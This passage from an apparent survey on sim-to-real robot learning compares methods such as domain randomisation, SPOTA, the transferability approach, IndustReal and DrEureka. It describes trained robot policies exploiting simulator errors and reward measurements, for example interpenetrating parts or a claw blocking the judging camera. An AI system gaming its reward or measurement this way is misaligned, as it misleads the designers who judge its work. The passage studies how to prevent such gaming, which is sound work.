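The designer also has to decide how many simulators are enough. Muratore and colleagues, who defined simulation optimisation bias, built a stopping rule into an algorithm called SPOTA. The algorithm trains a candidate policy on one random set of simulators. Starting from the candidate, it then trains several reference policies, each on a fresh set of its own. Finally, it runs the candidate on each reference policy's simulators and averages the difference in return:

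Ĝ = average of [J(θ_ref, ξ) − J(θ_cand, ξ)]

Each reference policy has an advantage over the candidate because it trained on exactly these simulators. If it still barely beats the candidate, specialising gains little, and the candidate probably does not depend much on the quirks of its own simulators. SPOTA calculates an upper confidence limit for Ĝ and stops when the limit falls below a chosen threshold. Otherwise it increases the number of simulators and trains a new candidate. This needs a lot of simulation. If ten reference policies each train on as many simulators as the candidate, only one eleventh of the simulated experience trains the policy that the robot will run.

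Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on two real machines without further training. On the ball-balancer, which tilts a plate to roll a ball to its centre, each policy made 40 runs of four seconds. On the cart-pole, which moves a cart to keep a pole upright, each policy made 10 runs of eight seconds. Policies trained on a single simulator, with the manufacturer's parameter values, had solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines they succeeded in only two ball-balancer runs and no cart-pole runs. Policies trained with randomisation succeeded in most cases.

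These results support randomisation more than they support the stopping rule, because EPOpt, one of the successful methods, randomises the simulator but has no such rule. The failures also may not have involved exploitation. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the single simulator had the wrong friction value for the ball-balancer, which could make a policy fail even if it never exploited a simulator error.

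Every policy lost more performance on the cart-pole than on the ball-balancer. The team blames effects that the simulator left out, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. SPOTA's estimate assumes that the real machine lies within the randomised range, but a worn gear may not match any combination of parameters in that range.

### Choosing which simulators to train on

Standard domain randomisation draws every value in a range equally often, so a policy may spend most of its training on easy cases. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) trains a second network to distinguish runs in a randomised simulator from runs in the default one. It rewards a sampling algorithm for proposing parameters that make the runs easy to tell apart, so the policy trains more often on the settings that change its behaviour most.

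The team compared the two approaches on small hobby arms, using a target-touching task with eight randomised parameters and a puck-pushing task with two. For each method, they trained five policies in simulation and tested each on 25 goals, giving 125 runs per condition. They also varied the real motors' torque and the real puck's friction. Policies trained with active sampling generally did as well as or better than the others, and their results varied less.

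Active sampling still depends on sensible ranges for the simulator's parameters. In a simulated landing task, Mehta and colleagues at first included engine strengths so low that a safe landing was almost impossible. The algorithm concentrated on those cases, and the resulting policies were useless until the team narrowed the range. Because this failure appears in simulation, a range that is too wide is easy to spot before the policy is tried on a robot.

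### Why varying friction cannot repair a contact rule

Randomising a parameter does nothing about an error that is present at every value of that parameter. The friction pyramid, which some engines use in place of a cone, is a simple case. If N is the force pressing two surfaces together, the pyramid allows a friction force of up to μN towards its sides and √2 · μN towards its corners. The ratio is

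(√2 · μN) / (μN) = √2 ≈ 1.41

A policy that pushes off diagonally gets 41% more grip whatever the friction coefficient μ is, so it keeps this advantage in every simulator even if a designer draws μ from anywhere between 0.2 and 1.2. This makes q equal to 1 in the earlier inequality.

Randomising the friction rule itself would help, for example by having the engine turn the pyramid to a random angle at the start of each episode. A push in any given direction would then get between 0 and 41% too much grip. The average excess would be about 12% in every direction, so no direction would be better than another on average, and a slightly wider range for μ could cover that 12%. However, the designer would need to know about the pyramid to use this method.

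Running the policy in a second physics engine requires less knowledge. Many groups that train walking robots in a PhysX-based simulator run the finished policy in MuJoCo before trying it on hardware. This check exposes errors that the engines do not share, such as the basket wall that threw out a can far more often in PhysX than in MuJoCo. It misses errors common to both, such as a motor model that ignores heat.

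### Learning where the simulator is wrong

The transferability approach of Koos, Mouret and Doncieux uses a few real trials to learn which behaviours the simulator gets wrong. Mouret and colleagues illustrate it with a small four-legged robot whose gaits had two adjustable numbers, one for the resting angles of its joints and one for the size of their swing. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs of evolution in simulation, the best gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but only 411 on the robot.

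Because only two numbers defined each gait, the team could map almost every possible gait, using 5,500 runs on the real robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one appeared to have only one important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits that scored highly in simulation hardly moved the real robot. Elsewhere, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. So the simulator was reliable for some gaits, and the problem was to find them without thousands of real trials.

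The algorithm gives each gait two scores, its simulated distance and a prediction of how well the simulation matches reality. Every 20 generations, the real robot tries the gait that differs most from the rest of the population, and the program measures the mismatch D between the real and simulated paths. For an untested gait, it estimates the mismatch by averaging the tested ones, with more weight on similar gaits:

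D(x) = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In a common version, wᵢ is 1 divided by the squared difference between the two gaits. The team measured this difference using the simulated distance, the robot's average height and its final heading. Suppose a low, steady gait had a mismatch of 0.1 and a bouncing gait had 0.9. If a new gait is twice as close to the bouncing gait as to the steady one, the bouncing gait gets four times the weight, so the new gait's estimated mismatch is (4 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.74. Evolution then favours gaits that are fast and likely to transfer.

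Predicting which gaits will fail can be much easier than learning the real speed of each one, which would amount to learning a new simulator from a handful of trials. A simple rule may be enough to predict failure. For instance, many simulated robots jump unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on height would exclude them all.

With about ten real trials, the method found gaits that covered nearly the same distance in simulation and reality. On the real robot, these gaits went further than those from any of the alternatives, which included evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 trials and evolving them in simulation, then fine-tuning them on the robot for ten steps. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues later applied the approach to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. Training mostly in simulation can save a lot of robot time.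 *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) cites a grasping system that learned without a simulator and needed about 800,000 real grasps, which took two months on 6 to 14 robot arms.

However, the method avoids some of the best real gaits. The fastest gait in the simulator and the fastest in reality each covered about 1,500 millimetres, and the algorithm found neither. Simulators are worst at modelling slipping feet and dynamic gaits, in which the robot is often off balance and small errors grow quickly, so the algorithm avoids such gaits even if they would be excellent on the real robot.

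The approach also doesn't penalize unwanted behaviour that the simulator predicts correctly. If a real arm flips a Lego brick just as the simulated one did, the mismatch is close to zero, so the flip would get a high transferability score as well as its undeserved reward.

### Discounting impossible contacts

A robot that assembles parts can't avoid contact, so it needs another way to deal with unreliable physics. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained policies to put pegs into holes and fit gears together. In simulation, a peg can sink slightly into the side of the socket, which makes a tight fit easier than it should be. Their simulation-aware policy update measures the deepest overlap d between the parts in each attempt. Attempts with an overlap above a limit d₀ don't count towards training. The others count with a weight of

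w = 1 − tanh(d / d₀)

where tanh is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. With a limit of one millimetre, an attempt with 0.1 millimetres of overlap keeps 90% of its reward, and one with 0.5 millimetres keeps 54%. Cheating by overlap therefore earns less than a clean insertion, and the method needs no real trials to know that solid parts should not overlap.

The policies transferred to a real Franka arm without further training, with success rates from just over 80% to nearly 100% depending on the task. These results don't show how much the discount contributed, because Tang and colleagues also introduced a reward based on how well the parts' shapes line up, a gradual increase in difficulty, and a controller that corrects small positioning errors on the real arm.

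The discount reduces reward only for errors that involve overlap. An arm that relied on too much friction, or on a motor that never weakens, would keep its full reward. The box surfers in hide-and-seek, who moved using a force with no source, would also keep theirs.

### Rewards and ranges written by a language model

Designers usually choose rewards and randomisation ranges by trial and error. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to choose both. GPT-4 first wrote several reward functions for a task, and the team's program trained a policy with each and kept the best policy. The program then ran that policy in simulation, changing one parameter at a time, to find the values at which it still worked. GPT-4 used these values to choose the randomisation ranges for the final training.

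On a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, the resulting policies ran 34% faster and 20% farther than a policy trained with a human-designed reward and ranges. The same procedure taught the robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

When instructed to aim for safe behaviour as well as speed, GPT-4 added reward terms for smooth movements, moderate torque and a stable posture. Without the safety instructions, its rewards produced fast running in simulation but unnatural gaits that did not carry over to the real robot. The safety terms probably help because simulated motors are most unrealistic during sudden, forceful movements. Reward terms meant only to protect the hardware may therefore also prevent some exploits of the simulator's physics.

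But the ranges come from what a simulated policy can tolerate, not from measurements of the real robot, so they could miss the real values. A language model also writes the reward, so the stated goal can be wrong if the model misinterprets what people want.

### Humanoids and legged robots in 2025 and 2026

Current training combines several of these methods. Thousands of simulated robots practise in parallel with randomised masses, friction and motor strength, while the program pushes them at random moments. The reward usually penalises high torque and abrupt changes in commands. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes training walking policies for two humanoids this way on a single graphics card, with deliberately few reward terms.

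Randomisation alone is not enough for athletic movements. In *ASAP*, He, Gao and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy in simulation to make a Unitree G1 humanoid copy human movements such as jumps and kicks. They recorded the real robot attempting these movements, then trained a network to adjust the commands in the simulator so that the simulated motion matched the recordings. They trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, then ran it on the real robot without the correction. For the physical G1, they corrected only the ankle joints, partly because correcting the full body would have needed far more data. Collecting the data also made the robots' motors overheat.

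*ASAP* tries to correct the simulator for dynamic gaits, while the transferability approach avoids them. The correction is reliable only near the recorded movements. Simulators learned entirely from data have the same weakness, and Li and colleagues' uncertainty penalty is one way to address it.

Rewarding a robot for copying human movement also limits how it can exploit its goal. A humanoid that is rewarded for matching a recorded walk is unlikely to learn to slide along on its hips, as Batra and colleagues' humanoid did. This method works only when a person can demonstrate the task and the robot's body is similar to a human's.

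### Is a more accurate simulator the answer?

The most direct fix is to correct the simulator's physics, which worked for wall sliding in Habitat and for the first *RoboBuilder* simulator. In both cases, the team had found the errors by comparing simulated and real behaviour.

Making the simulator more realistic overall has a weaker record. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained four-legged robots to navigate buildings using two types of simulator. One computed the forces on every leg, while the other moved the robot's body at the commanded speed. Policies from the simpler type transferred better to a real Spot robot. Policies trained in the detailed type got less practice because it ran slowly, and they adapted to inaccuracies in the simulated leg movements. The simpler type had no leg physics to exploit, and Spot's own controller, which already worked, handled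 the walking.

Jakobi's T-maze experiment made the same trade-off. His simulator ran about 3,000 times faster than the real robot on a 1990s workstation. A version 100 times slower would have needed 17 days instead of four hours, and the extra detail might only have given evolution more false features to exploit. Added detail can also be wrong. When Kadian and colleagues added simulated motion errors to their replica, it became a worse guide to the real LoCoBot.

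These cases support using a simple simulator mainly when the designer knows in advance what the behaviour should depend on. For navigation, the simulator needs to model walls and distances, but it can leave out the robot's legs if a separate controller handles them. For a gripper that tilts a box against a wall, contact must be simulated accurately, so Zhou and Held made their simulator more precise before training. An open-ended search is harder to prepare for because it may find a strategy that depends on a feature nobody thought to model, and extra accuracy then helps only if it covers that feature.

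### What the methods leave untouched

Neither a more accurate simulator nor randomisation would have stopped the claw from blocking the camera. Randomisation normally leaves the reward function unchanged, as Mehta and colleagues note. Jakobi's principle could in theory extend to the judge. If the judge's camera moved between trials, a claw lined up with it in one trial would be out of line in the next. This would work only if the policy couldn't tell where the camera was.

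Most of the methods in the table therefore have to be combined with a separate check on the judge and the goal.

| Method | Exploits of the physics | Exploits of the measurement | Exploits of the stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakobi's noise between trials | Prevents those that use features the designer knows are false | Untouched, unless the judge's view also varies | Untouched |
| Domain randomisation, including SPOTA and active sampling | Reduces those that need particular parameter values, but not those that use a wrong rule | Untouched, unless the judge's view also varies | Untouched |
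| Transferability approach | Avoids behaviours resembling those that failed to match in real trials, including some good ones | Untouched | Untouched |
| *IndustReal*'s discount | Reduces those that involve overlapping parts | Untouched | Untouched |
| *DrEureka*'s rewards and ranges | Discourages violent movements and varies the chosen parameters | Untouched | May improve or worsen the goal |
| Correcting the simulator from real runs | Removes those that the runs reveal | Untouched | Untouched |
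| Re-rendering images with other objects reset | Untouched | Removes rewards for moving the wrong object | Untouched |
| Asking a person about high-scoring images | Untouched | Corrects false successes that the person can recognise | Untouched, unless the person judges the intended result |
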